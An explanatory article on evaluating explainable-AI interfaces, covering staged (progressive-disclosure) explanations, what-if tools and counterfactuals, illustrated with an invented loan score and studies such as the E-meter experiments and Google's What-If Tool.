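# Progressive disclosure and "what if" tools for testing automated decisions

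## What it means to test an automated decision

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes, or recommends to a person, based on data about a case. Examples include whether to grant a loan, admit a student, or flag a payment as fraud. Many of these programs are scoring models, which turn facts about someone into a number and compare it with a cut-off. A scoring model can be short enough to fit on an index card, or it can be a neural network with so many interacting parts that even its developers cannot follow a single case through it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make such systems understandable. Its most familiar product is the static explanation, a fixed chart or paragraph that the reader cannot query or change.

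Progressive disclosure gives a short answer first and adds detail in later steps, usually when the user asks. A what-if tool lets the user edit the inputs of a case, run the model again and see the new output. With a counterfactual explanation, the user doesn't have to search for a change to the inputs that would have given a different decision, because the program computes one and states it. Researchers can measure whether any of these methods help people tell a right decision from a wrong one, or only make people feel that they understand the system better, provided they first decide what they are measuring.

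### One refused loan

Take an invented lender with a very simple rule:

score = 2 × (income ÷ $10,000) + years in current job − 3 × missed payments

The lender approves applicants who score 10 or above. An applicant earning $40,000, with three years in the job and one missed payment, scores 8 + 3 − 3 = 8, so the lender refuses the application.

With a staged explanation, the applicant first reads that the score was 8 and the cut-off is 10. A click shows the contributions: 8 points from income, 3 from the job, and minus 3 for the missed payment. Another click might show the whole rule, or the credit record behind the missed payment. XAI researchers call an explanation of one case local and an explanation of the whole model global, so an applicant who opens the rule moves from a local explanation to a global one.

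In a what-if tool, the applicant changes their income from $40,000 to $50,000 and gets a score of 10, which is an approval. If they restore the original income and enter four years in the job, they get 9, still a refusal. Five years gives 10. Deleting the missed payment gives 11. After a few edits like these, an attentive applicant could work out the weights without seeing the rule.

A counterfactual explanation might read, "With an income of $50,000, you would have been approved." Two more years in the job or no missed payment would also have led to approval, so the program has to select which change to report. The selection matters because the applicant cannot undo a missed payment and may be unable to raise their income to $50,000. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) distinguishes counterfactuals from "actionable recourse", meaning advice on what to do.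 For example, telling a refused 55-year-old that a 50-year-old would have got the loan is a counterfactual, while advice to cancel some credit cards is recourse.

A what-if tool takes inputs from the user and returns an outcome, while a counterfactual explanation starts from a desired outcome and works back to inputs. Interface researchers call these the "what if" and "how to" questions. Much of that vocabulary comes from work on context-aware systems, which act on sensor readings without waiting for a command (a phone that silences itself in a meeting, for example). *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) made the case for two other questions, "why" and "why not". Lim and Dey also found that users ask a wider range of questions, and built a toolkit that generated explanations for eight types, including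 "what if" and "how to". *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes wanting to know what the system would have done if something had been different in its list of reasons people seek explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) illustrates the "how to" question with a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved.

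### Who is doing the testing

People other than the applicant also have reasons to probe this score. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles around a machine-learning system and illustrates them with a loan: the firm that built the model, the counter staff who run it, the senior employees who set the policy that uses its output, the applicant, the past borrowers whose data trained it, and the regulator or ombudsman who may investigate. Three kinds of user are enough for most studies of interfaces.

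The applicant wants the loan or, failing that, grounds to challenge the refusal. The reviewer, who may overrule the system, needs to know which of many files were scored wrongly. The developer cares about patterns across thousands of files and can change the scoring rule. These interests can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may not want applicants to understand the score too well, for fear that they will game it.

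These labels describe what someone is trying to do, but they are a poor guide to what that person knows. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to role-based schemes for this reason in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. An outside auditor may want the same fine-grained detail as a developer without having the developer's training, and a doctor and a patient can both count as "consumers" of one diagnosis. They also count lived experience as a kind of knowledge. This matters in the loan case, where the applicant may be the only person who knows whether the payment was really missed.

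### Three questions that come apart

Someone testing the loan score could be asking how the model behaves, whether this decision is correct, or whether the lender should use the rule at all.

Suppose a clerk entered the missed payment by mistake. Every explanation described above would still be accurate, because the model did subtract 3 points, and a what-if tool would confirm this. But the score should have been 11, and the refusal was wrong. Establishing that requires evidence from outside the model, such as a bank statement. Checking a particular decision against such evidence is verification, and it takes more than knowing how the model reached its answer.

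Now suppose the record is accurate. The applicant scores 8 and the lender has followed its own policy to the letter. Whether the refusal was correct then depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to pick out people who would default, nobody will ever find out about this one, because the lender made no loan. (Experimenters get round the difficulty by choosing cases whose answers they already know.)

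Even if the score predicts default very well, its points for years in the current job still count against someone who left work to nurse a parent. Whether a lender may do that is a question of law and policy, which testing different inputs can't answer. Conversely, a rule that nobody could defend will still decide many individual cases correctly.

Knowing how the model behaves can still help with the other two questions. A reviewer who sees "minus 3, missed payment" knows which record to check, and according to one theory, explanations improve decisions only when they allow that kind of check. Górski similarly argues that an applicant who learns that age led to a refusal has an argument to take to court. But an explanation only provides evidence, and someone still has to check the record or make the argument.

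Lawyers and philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. Górski argues that a refused borrower needs a justification based on legal and social norms, which a technical account of the score does not provide. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what a decision record must contain for a later reader to explain, re-derive and challenge the decision, and holds that a record can fully meet that standard even if the decision was wrong. Brandes notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union likewise treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

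Even the question about behaviour is harder to answer for complicated models. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. The loan score's explanation is faithful because it is the rule itself. A common technique for neural networks is to fit a simpler model around the complicated one and explain the simpler one, so the explanation can be clear and still misdescribe the original. A language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer, may also read well without being what led to the answer.

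### How studies keep score

Researchers use a fairly stable set of measures, though not always under the same names.

| Measure | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Objective understanding | How well a person predicts the model's output on test cases |
| Self-reported understanding | Ratings of statements such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the system |
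| Workload | Ratings of mental effort, sometimes with time taken |
| Accuracy | Share of the person's final decisions that are right |
| Agreement | Share of final decisions that match the system's output |
| Switching | Share of decisions the person changes after seeing the output |
| Over-reliance | How often the person accepts the output when it is wrong |
| Under-reliance | How often the person rejects the output when it is right |

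The usual test of objective understanding is a quiz in which people predict what the model will decide in a new case, such as a new applicant. Cheng and colleagues designed one for a university-admissions model. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction, presumably to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses. Such a quiz tests whether people understand how the model behaves, not whether its decisions are right.

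To illustrate the behavioural measures, suppose the loan score is right on 80 of 100 files. One reviewer accepts every output, which gives 100% agreement, 80% accuracy and over-reliance on all 20 errors. A colleague accepts 72 of the 80 right outputs and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Agreement drops to 80%, but accuracy rises to 84%, because the colleague corrects 12 wrong outputs and overturns only 8 right ones. If the colleague would have been right on only 75% of the files alone, this is complementary performance, meaning that person and system together do better than either alone. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) urge evaluators to measure that joint performance and not just the system's or the user's.

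Accuracy alone doesn't show how reviewers use advice, because a reviewer who agrees with the system's approval might have approved the file anyway. Many experiments therefore record a decision before the participant sees the output and another one after. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a participant who began wrong switched to the system's right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a participant who began right kept their answer when the system was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Twenty of them used the before-and-after design, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. Twenty also relied on novices, so their numbers may not apply to professional loan officers.

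Comparisons between interfaces also need informational parity, which means that all groups can obtain the same information and only the manner of interaction differs. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a what-if tool has seen dozens of cases, while someone reading a static explanation may have seen one. If the first person does better on a quiz, the extra information could be the reason.

### Why a satisfied user may still be wrong

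Ratings are easy to collect and somewhat informative. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and built a questionnaire to measure it. When eight volunteers tried it, explanations by experts averaged 42.75 and deliberately poor ones 30.00. The gap is large, though it comes from very few people, and it suggests that users can often spot a sparse or muddled explanation. But the ratings only measure how well users feel they understand. Hoffman and colleagues note that people sometimes overestimate their understanding of complex systems, and that having to spell it out can correct this.

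*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's ratings of a simulated AI with the decisions they made using it. Participants judged from 24 photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI, which was wrong on a quarter of the meals, gave a recommendation and explained it with either four similar meals as examples or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The 65 people who saw explanations saw both kinds. Of these, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and the group gave it higher trust ratings, though self-reported understanding did not differ between the two. Yet when the recommendation was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with the examples and 48% of the time with the ingredient list.

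A prediction quiz would not have revealed the problem either. In a companion experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of judging the meals themselves. They scored 64% with either kind of explanation, and most preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the quiz forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skim it and accept the advice. The experiments involved meals rather than loans, and the participants were online crowd workers, but a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results. Explanations of either kind did raise overall accuracy, from 68% to 74%, and the results don't show that people always prefer the less useful explanation. They do show that we can't infer that users caught the errors from the fact that they liked the explanation.

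Trust is also an unreliable proxy. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation hid the bias. A high trust rating is good only if the system deserves that trust, which the rating doesn't measure.

Some recent studies still measure only participants' ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raise perceived understanding and perceived trust, which leaves open whether participants' understanding was correct. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) also recorded behaviour. Participants valued the explanations, but did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. However, eye tracking showed that when explanations were on the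 screen, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking.

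## Revealing an explanation in stages

Extra lines of explanation can compete for attention with the work itself, as they did in the nurse-scheduling experiment. Progressive disclosure rations them.

The designer of a staged explanation chooses what the first layer shows, what opens the next layer, who or what controls that step, and where the layers stop. The first layer usually shows the outcome and perhaps a one-sentence reason, though it could also show a warning or a doubtful input. The next layer can open after a click, a typed question, or an event such as the system's confidence falling below some level. The reader or the program can control this step, or the designer can fix the order in advance. The deepest layer might hold every input and its weight, the records behind the inputs, a description of the model's training data, or a what-if tool.

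### An idea from office software

In April 1981 Xerox announced the Star, an office computer with icons, windows and a mouse. Objects on its screen had a couple of hundred different properties in all, such as a character's font and size. The Star displayed these on "property sheets", forms that appeared when the user selected an object and pressed a key. Each sheet listed only the properties relevant to that kind of object. The Star's designers, writing in Byte (1982), called this an example of progressive disclosure, which they defined as "hiding complexity until it is needed". The sheets also hid some of their own options. According to a caption from a later retrospective, reproduced in GUIdebook's *The Xerox Star* (2005), the box for typing an unusual line height stayed hidden until the user chose "Other".

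In the same Byte article, the designers also wrote that a well-designed system makes everything relevant to a task visible on the screen, a rule in tension with progressive disclosure. One reason they gave was that users can test their understanding through small experiments when the effects are visible. The two rules can coexist in a word processor, because someone typing a letter rarely needs to see the line height. They are harder to reconcile when the task is checking a decision, because the checker often doesn't know in advance which detail is relevant.

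The best-known early evidence for hiding features comes from IBM. In *Training wheels in a user interface*, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers (1984) took a commercial word processor and blocked the error states that typically trapped beginners. Users who chose a blocked function saw a message that it was not available, as Jakob Nielsen recounts in *Progressive Disclosure* (2026), a guide for interface designers. People who learned on the restricted version learned substantially faster and did better on a comprehension test afterwards. A control group with the full program spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from the errors that the training version blocked. In a companion paper, *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, Carroll and Carrithers reported more efficient learning in two experiments, one on learning by doing and one on learning "by the book".

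These good results for word processors don't transfer neatly to explanations. The training wheels hid mistakes the user might make, but the first layer of an explanation can hide mistakes the system has already made, which a person checking the system wants to find.

### The refused loan in three layers

Suppose again that the applicant who scored 8 against a cut-off of 10 should have scored 11, because a clerk entered the missed payment by mistake.

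| Layer | What the applicant sees | Can they spot the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Refused. You scored 8 and needed 10." | No. Nothing mentions a payment. |
| 2 | Income: 8 points. Current job: 3. Missed payments: −3. | Yes, if they remember paying on time. |
| 3 | The payment's date and amount, and the account it came from | Yes, and they can compare the entry with a bank statement. |

An applicant who stops at the first layer gets an accurate account of how the lender reached its answer, since 8 is less than 10, and has no reason to doubt it. The second layer gives them something to doubt, but they need the third to verify it.

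What people learn from the second layer also depends on how the designer shortens it. Showing the largest contributions first helps them understand the score, but a contribution's size has little to do with the chance that somebody entered the underlying information wrongly. Here income is the largest, so a layer with room for one line would read "Income: 8 points" and leave out the missed payment.

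Detail can also mislead. Suppose the clerk made a second mistake and recorded six years in the job instead of three. The score becomes 8 + 6 − 3 = 11, which is what it should have been, and the lender approves the loan. Anyone who opens the second layer will find two errors in three inputs and may wrongly conclude that the approval was a mistake too. Users of a real system ran into both problems. A total hid some errors, and some details looked like errors but weren't.

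### The E-meter studies

Springer and Whittaker (2018) based their case for staged explanations in *Progressive Disclosure* on the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It works much like the loan score. The program has a list of 600 weighted words and updates a running total whenever the user types one. A gauge fills and turns green as the total rises, or empties and turns red as it falls. The weights came from 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods. On a scale from 0 to 100, the meter's ratings are off by about 16 points on average, so its users had plenty of errors to notice.

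Springer and Whittaker chose emotion partly because people know how they felt and could therefore notice the model's mistakes, whereas few patients could say whether a medical program had diagnosed them correctly. The experimenters compared two versions that ran the same model. The document-level version showed only the gauge. The word-level version also coloured each word as the user typed it, to show how the model had scored it.

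For Study 1 they recruited 100 people through Amazon's crowdwork site and kept 74, excluding the other 26 based on their answers to open-ended questions. Participants first watched animations of both versions processing Latin filler text, so that nobody could judge the meter on particular words. They expected the word-level version to be more accurate, with an average rating of 4.57 against 4.24. The printed test result, t(73) = 5.452 with p = 0.022, is inconsistent, but the numbers would match if 5.452 were an F statistic, so the difference is probably real, though small. Each participant then used both versions, in varying order, to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience.

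Afterwards, participants no longer preferred the word-level display. When asked which version they would use again, 37 chose it and 37 chose the gauge alone. Trust ratings did not differ significantly. Thirteen participants complained that the coloured words were distracting, but a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions, so overload does not obviously explain the change in preference.

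Participants' written comments suggest another reason some preferred the gauge alone. Nearly a quarter of those who did said it took the context of their writing into account, but the model only adds up individual words. With less to look at, these people credited the gauge with an ability it lacked. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general hazard, in which readers infer things that an explanation never told them. People who saw the colours noticed mistakes. One had used the word "isolated" for the most negative thought in the piece and could not overlook that it was marked unimportant, a mistake the gauge alone would have hidden.

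Springer and Whittaker concluded that simplified feedback may benefit users at first, because it hides potential errors and helps them build a working idea of how the system operates. That is reasonable advice for getting people started with a program, and they hope staging will improve acceptance of intelligent systems. It is much less suitable for judging whether a program deserves acceptance. The participants who admired the meter's grasp of context liked it better than the one who got stuck on "isolated", even though that participant had learned something true about the meter and they had learned something false.

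Still, the word-level display confused some people. In Study 2, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students while they used the meter, and analysed 10 of the interviews because two had no audio. Everyone saw the gauge. Six also saw the coloured words as they typed, and the other six saw them only after they had finished writing and clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students were puzzled that the meter scored the word "I" as slightly negative. The weight looks like a bug but was defensible, because earlier research has linked heavy use of "I" to depression and low mood.

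Four of the 12 thought the colours contradicted the gauge. They had assumed that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words, and were confused when a passage with more green words got a negative rating. One strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones. One student worked this out during the interview, after noticing how far "upset" had moved the gauge. The detail improved that student's understanding because it contradicted a first guess. Hiding it would have avoided the confusion, but the student would have kept the wrong guess.

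Neither study measured objective understanding or how well people caught wrong ratings. The work led to a proposal to reveal explanations in stages, an idea that came partly from one student's reaction. After seeing the coloured words, the student asked to press the button again, and said "Damn it" when told there was nothing more to see.

Springer and Whittaker's design would let that student reveal more of the explanation with each press. The E-meter would first show only the gauge. The first press would bring up a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words. The next would show a handful of words that contributed most, which would suit the students who had wanted to see only the "big emotionally heavy words". Another would show the remaining words, and further presses could bring up a description of how the researchers collected the data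 or a summary of the model.

*Progressive Disclosure* (Whittaker and Springer, 2020), an extended version of the work, contains four studies, two of them new. One new study examined why the preference vanished. Seeing how the meter worked could help people form a model of it, but could also lower their opinion of its accuracy by exposing its errors. The other followed people's reactions as they used the system. They were more likely to consult the explanation, and reported more insight from it, while they were still working out how the system operated. If loan reviewers behave the same way, they will open the deeper layers in their first week and rarely afterwards, although later files are just as likely to contain a clerk's mistake.

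### Separating the stages from the detail

A staged explanation often contains more information than the short one it replaces, so a comparison between them doesn't test staging alone. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) varied the staging and the amount of detail separately. Their explanations described an AI system's training data, which a staged explanation might put in its deepest layer. Such descriptions typically cover how the developers collected the data, what it contains and what they meant it for. Anik and Bunt used a 2×2 design, presenting both summary and detailed explanations with and without progressive disclosure. At each level of detail, the staged and unstaged versions contained the same information.

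Thirty-two participants used the explanations to assess an AI system, answered questionnaires and gave interviews. The detailed explanations raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding, and participants preferred them even though they also raised workload. Staging did not effectively reduce the workload, but it did improve participants' perception of how much they had learned. In a companion workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt add that staging had no meaningful effect on trust or perceived understanding. They report an average workload of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for the detailed explanations, which is moderate. There may not have been much overload for staging to relieve.

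Anik describes the results more favorably on his project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, than the paper does. He writes that combining full detail with staging "consistently outperformed all alternatives", produced the best critiques of the AI system, and kept workload close to that of the summaries. He also writes that users preferred the summaries, which is the opposite of the published result. The paper is more reliable on each of these points.

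The size of the groups is less clear. According to the project page, each participant received one of the four versions at random, and an even split would put eight people in each group. But participants preferred detailed explanations to summaries, which they could hardly have done without seeing both, so some comparisons may have been between versions seen by the same people. Either way, a study of 32 people can easily miss a modest reduction in workload.

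The experiment's measure of actual understanding was also weak, as Anik and Bunt acknowledge. They asked participants to list the system's advantages and disadvantages and scored the accuracy of these critiques. Participants could write a plausible list without understanding the system deeply, and different people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. So the clearest benefit of staging in this study is that participants felt they had learned, but the study didn't have a good test of whether they had.

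Their results seem to conflict with the E-meter's in one respect. Short feedback led some E-meter users to overestimate the system, whereas Anik and Bunt's summaries sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful, and the added detail raised trust. The type of detail probably explains the difference. Coloured words show how the system handled a case whose right answer the user knows, so they can expose a mistake. A thorough description of a dataset shows that somebody was careful, but it contains no individual decisions for the reader to fault. More layers will therefore not necessarily make a reader more critical, even if every layer is accurate.

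### Layers that people liked

In the doctoral dissertation *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) tried staged explanations on mock-ups of two commercial products. The first was Notion's AI text editor, which continues text from a prompt. Thirty volunteers supplied prompts and commented on the designs. The mock-up highlighted keywords in the prompt, played a short video about how language models represent words as numbers, showed a word cloud, and then suggested better prompts. A bar showed the system's "transparency" rising from low to high as the user moved through the stages.

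People liked the staged explanation. They rated transparency as low on the first screen, and all of them rated it medium or higher by the last. This is weak evidence because a bar on the screen had been showing them that transparency was increasing. In the survey, 92.2% found the explanation of how the system chose its suggested prompts useful, but only 53.3% found the prompts themselves useful, so some people evidently valued the explanation even though they had little use for the prompts.

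There was also a problem of faithfulness. Muralidhar's method chose the highlighted words by picking out nouns, verbs and adjectives in the prompt and looking for words that occurred often in the text. It did not measure which words had influenced the language model. One participant nevertheless reported being able to see clearly "what words the AI found most important". Staging can make this kind of misunderstanding worse, because each click feels like a step closer to the machinery even if none of the layers describes it. (Staged displays of a language model's own written reasoning raise the same question in a different form.)

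Muralidhar's second mock-up was for Docus, a tool that suggests diagnoses from a list of symptoms. The mock-up put follow-up questions and recommended tests on separate screens, and clicking a highlighted symptom opened a diagram linking it to the suggested illness. A doctor could check the diagram against medical knowledge, so it might help verify the diagnosis even if the model had reached it in some other way. Eight doctors and eight medical students gave interviews, and about 50 members of the public filled in a survey.

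The doctors agreed that smaller portions would help people understand the output, but at least four thought the tool revealed too much to patients. All of them found the list of recommended tests alarming and wanted it removed or moved to the end. One member of the public expected the staged version to reduce anxiety by showing what the tool had ruled out, while another thought it could seem condescending. The disagreement is about who should decide what a patient sees, and a study of preferences can't settle that. Neither of Muralidhar's studies had a control group or asked participants to find a wrong output.

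### Who opens the next layer

A deeper layer doesn't help readers who never open it, and there are signs that many won't. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a user study of decision-support systems, had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed otherwise. It also questions whether people need to read an explanation closely to benefit from it. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), one interviewee observed that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and experts complained of explanations that amount to "30 plots slapped down". The paper recommends layers that the user controls, especially for people who are tired or in the middle of a busy shift. That seems right but incomplete. Someone who reads only one sentence loses little from staging, but what they learn depends on what the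 designer puts in that sentence.

Some people don't open a layer because it hasn't occurred to them to ask anything. During Muralidhar's interviews about the text editor, no participant asked how the system had chosen the highlighted words, but they all found that information useful when a later version offered it. An earlier experiment by Anik and Bunt (2024) offers similar evidence. They gave 39 people information about the training data of an automated hiring system, either as a continuous story or as questions and answers, and found that the format could affect both the emphasis and the accuracy of people's criticisms. According to the project page, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people with the question-and-answer version made more precise criticisms but looked only into what they already suspected. This claim is better treated as a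 plausible lead than as a finding, because Anik's other project page departs so far from its paper.

Surprise is probably the most reliable trigger for seeking more explanation. Springer and Whittaker draw on research into persuasion to argue that people rely on rough impressions of a system until it violates their expectations, and only then examine it closely. A creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan therefore has good reason to open the explanation, while an applicant whom the lender approves by mistake has little reason to.

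Detail that opens on request is more of a problem for the reviewer, who may open it only when the score clashes with their first impression. In the earlier example, the system scores 20 of 100 loan files wrongly. If the reviewer's first impression matches the wrong score on 12 of those 20, they never open the detail for those 12. Layers that open on request therefore help most with errors the reader already half suspects and least with errors the reader and the system share, which are a large part of over-reliance.

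The program could help with some of this by opening the second layer automatically whenever the model's result is uncertain, for instance when a score falls within a point of the cut-off. But the clerk's mistake produced a score of 8, two points short, so that rule would not have opened the layer, and the model cannot detect that the record is wrong. Nielsen expects AI agents that run for a week at a time to decide what to bring to the user's attention and what to leave in the log, but then the system being checked would choose the evidence that the user sees.

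Someone also has to decide who can see the most detailed layer. Muralidhar proposed two modes for the text editor, a regular one for ordinary users and a fully transparent one for experts and auditors, partly out of concern that users would exploit what they learned. The design gives a persistent user no way to move from the regular mode to the transparent one. Lenders also worry about people gaming their systems, so an applicant could well find that the layers open to them leave out the record they need.

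Current design advice doesn't help much with rare errors. Nielsen recommends using no more than two levels and choosing what goes on the first by how often people use it, with a rule of thumb that it should cover about 80% of tasks. This is sensible for software settings but close to backwards for checking decisions, because evidence of an error is ideally the information people need least often. Nielsen makes an exception for information critical to a decision, which he says must never be hidden. But he also suggests putting an AI answer's error bars and confidence caveats one level down, and those are surely critical to someone deciding whether to accept the answer.

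Anik and Bunt suggest warning labels, such as a note on an explanation of training data saying that it can't be used to verify individual predictions. They haven't tested this, but such a label might discourage people from reading too much into a simple first layer. The loan applicant still wouldn't learn about the missed payment, though. A fuller first layer would include it: "Refused. You scored 8 and needed 10. We have one missed payment on record." The extra sentence takes a moment to read and gives the applicant a fact they can contradict. This works because applicants know about their credit records. With a model that uses hundreds of inputs, the designer would have to guess which few are both likely to be wrong and familiar enough for the reader to recognise the mistake.

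In Springer and Whittaker's sketch for a medical risk score, the final layer is a what-if tool that lets the user change a patient's details and see how the predicted risk changes. They put it last because a user who keeps asking for more has shown enough interest to experiment. So a user who is satisfied with the first sentence of the explanation would never try changing an input.

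## Changing the inputs by hand

To change an input, a user needs access to the model and a case to start from. The user copies the case, edits one feature (an input such as income), runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. Someone who edits the original instead of a copy will soon lose track of which change moved the score. After each comparison, the user can restore the original value before trying another feature, or keep the edit and build on it. Most people start by restoring, so that each comparison reflects a single edit, but this can miss things, as a later example shows.

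### Google's What-If Tool

For a long time, testing a model with "what if" questions meant writing custom code. In September 2018 Google released the What-If Tool, which lets people do this through a visual interface. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) explain in *The What-If Tool* that it needs only a trained model and some sample data. It treats the model as a black box, sending in inputs and reading the outputs without looking at anything in between, so it can probe a neural network and a simple formula in the same way.

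Wexler and colleagues' running example uses US census records to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They compare a neural network with a simple linear model on 500 people and pick out one person for whom the two models give different predictions. The network gives this person a score of 0.336 for high income, below the cut-off of 0.5. The user changes the person's capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) from $3,411 to $20,000 and runs the network again. The score rises to 0.991, so the network now predicts a high income.

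The tool can also find the most similar person in the data for whom the model predicted the opposite outcome. Wexler and colleagues call this person a counterfactual, although the tool looks up a real case rather than computing a change. The nearest person with a high-income prediction was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had capital gains of $0. It seems odd that the network would predict a high income for someone with no gains and a low income for someone with $3,411.

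"Most similar" depends on a distance rule. For a numeric feature, the tool divides the difference between the two people's values by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For a categorical feature, a match counts as 0, and a mismatch counts as the probability that two people drawn from the data would share a value. By default, the tool adds up these distances across all the features.

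If incomes in a lender's data have a standard deviation of $20,000, a gap of $10,000 adds 0.5 to the distance between two applicants. If the lender has verified the income of 90% of applicants, two random applicants match on verification 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a mismatch adds 0.82. A mismatch between ten equally common occupations adds only 0.1. The nearest approved applicant is therefore more likely to have a different occupation than a different verification status, even though sending in a payslip may be far easier for the refused applicant than changing careers. TensorBoard, the Google dashboard that originally included the tool, later added an option for users to supply their own distance rule.

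### Sweeping one feature across its range

One way to resolve the puzzle about capital gains is to try many values instead of one. The What-If Tool automates this by holding the rest of the case fixed, stepping the chosen feature through ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, and plotting the model's output at each. Statisticians call the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For the refused loan applicant, the score is 4 at an income of $20,000, 8 at $40,000 and 16 at $80,000. The curve is a straight line that reaches the cut-off of 10 at $50,000.

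For the linear census model, the curve for capital gains also rises steadily. The neural network's curve starts high at zero, dips for small gains and rises again for large ones. About 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, so a zero is weak evidence about income, and the network had learned to give it little weight. A small gain was a sign of lower income. The edit and the nearest case were both accurate, but someone who had tried only $20,000 might have concluded that larger gains always raise the prediction.

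Widely spaced steps can hide a dip like this. Capital gains in the data run up to about $100,000, so ten evenly spaced values are roughly $11,000 apart, and a dip around $3,411 could fall between the first two. Users can set a narrower range, but they have little reason to unless they already suspect a dip.

An averaged curve, or partial dependence plot, describes the model's behaviour over many people. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, explains the procedure with age. The program sets everybody's age to 20, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. It then does the same for 30, 40 and so on. In symbols, for n people and a trial value z:

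average(z) = (1/n) × the sum, over every person i, of model(z, person i's other features)

(The What-If Tool uses "partial dependence plot" for both kinds of curve and calls the averaged one "global".)

In the simple loan score, another $10,000 of income adds 2 points for everyone, so the averaged curve has the same slope as each person's own. That stops being true when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a lender's model might add a point per year in the job for salaried staff and subtract one for contractors. If half the applicants are contractors, the averaged curve is flat, and years in the job appear not to matter. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns about this kind of cancellation. Plotting the one-person curves together would show half rising and half falling.

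### What people found with it

Wexler and colleagues report three examples of real use. In one, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 cases and a model already in production. The researcher edited some cases by hand, then moved on to the curves and saw that the curve for one feature, which they had expected to matter a lot, was completely flat for every case they looked at. A bug had stopped the feature from reaching the model in production, and it had gone unnoticed for some time.

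In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted its training data and eventually found that the code had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model "was just solving a different problem", as the engineer put it. Ordinary accuracy tests had missed this because the same faulty code had prepared the test data. Editing inputs seems to have played little part in this discovery, which came mainly from comparing the models and looking at the data.

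In the third case, MIT students wanted to know whether the Boston police stopped and frisked people fairly. They trained a model to imitate officers' decisions, using a sample from more than 150,000 records of encounters between 2011 and 2015. When they looked for the nearest encounter with the opposite outcome, it often differed only in the date, time and officer. Age, gender and race mattered, as the students had expected, but the officer's identity mattered most. This finding applies to the police only as far as the model imitates them well. An officer's identity could also stand in for something the records left out, such as the type of patrol.

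All three reports come from the tool's developers, who had a strong incentive to report successes, and there is no count of people who tried it and found nothing. Still, the two bugs were real errors in code, so the evidence doesn't rest on users feeling that they had learned something. Both discoveries also depended on what the user already knew; a flat curve was suspicious only to someone who expected a slope.

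The What-If Tool can also split the data by one or two features, such as sex and race, and show the model's accuracy and types of error for each group. In the census example, both models were more accurate for women and predicted high incomes much more often for men. The actual incomes in the data had a similar imbalance. The user can choose a definition of fairness and have the tool adjust the groups' cut-offs to satisfy it. Requiring high-income predictions for equal shares of men and women, which is a policy choice, raised the cut-off for men and lowered it for women.

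Calculating the accuracy figures in this comparison requires the correct answer for every case, but editing a case does not. The census records contain people's actual incomes, so the tool can count the model's mistakes. If a user adds an extra $16,589 in capital gains to a real person's record, nobody knows the correct income, because the edited record describes someone who doesn't exist. The user can see the model's new output for an edited case but usually can't look up whether it is right.

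The developers originally hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups, but testing showed that most of them couldn't use the tool because it required a trained model and a dataset. The eventual users were mainly students, data scientists and others with some machine-learning experience. Testing also led the developers to remove some interactivity. At first, moving a cut-off immediately rearranged all the data points on the screen, but users found the constant movement confusing and preferred a simpler table of errors and a chart.

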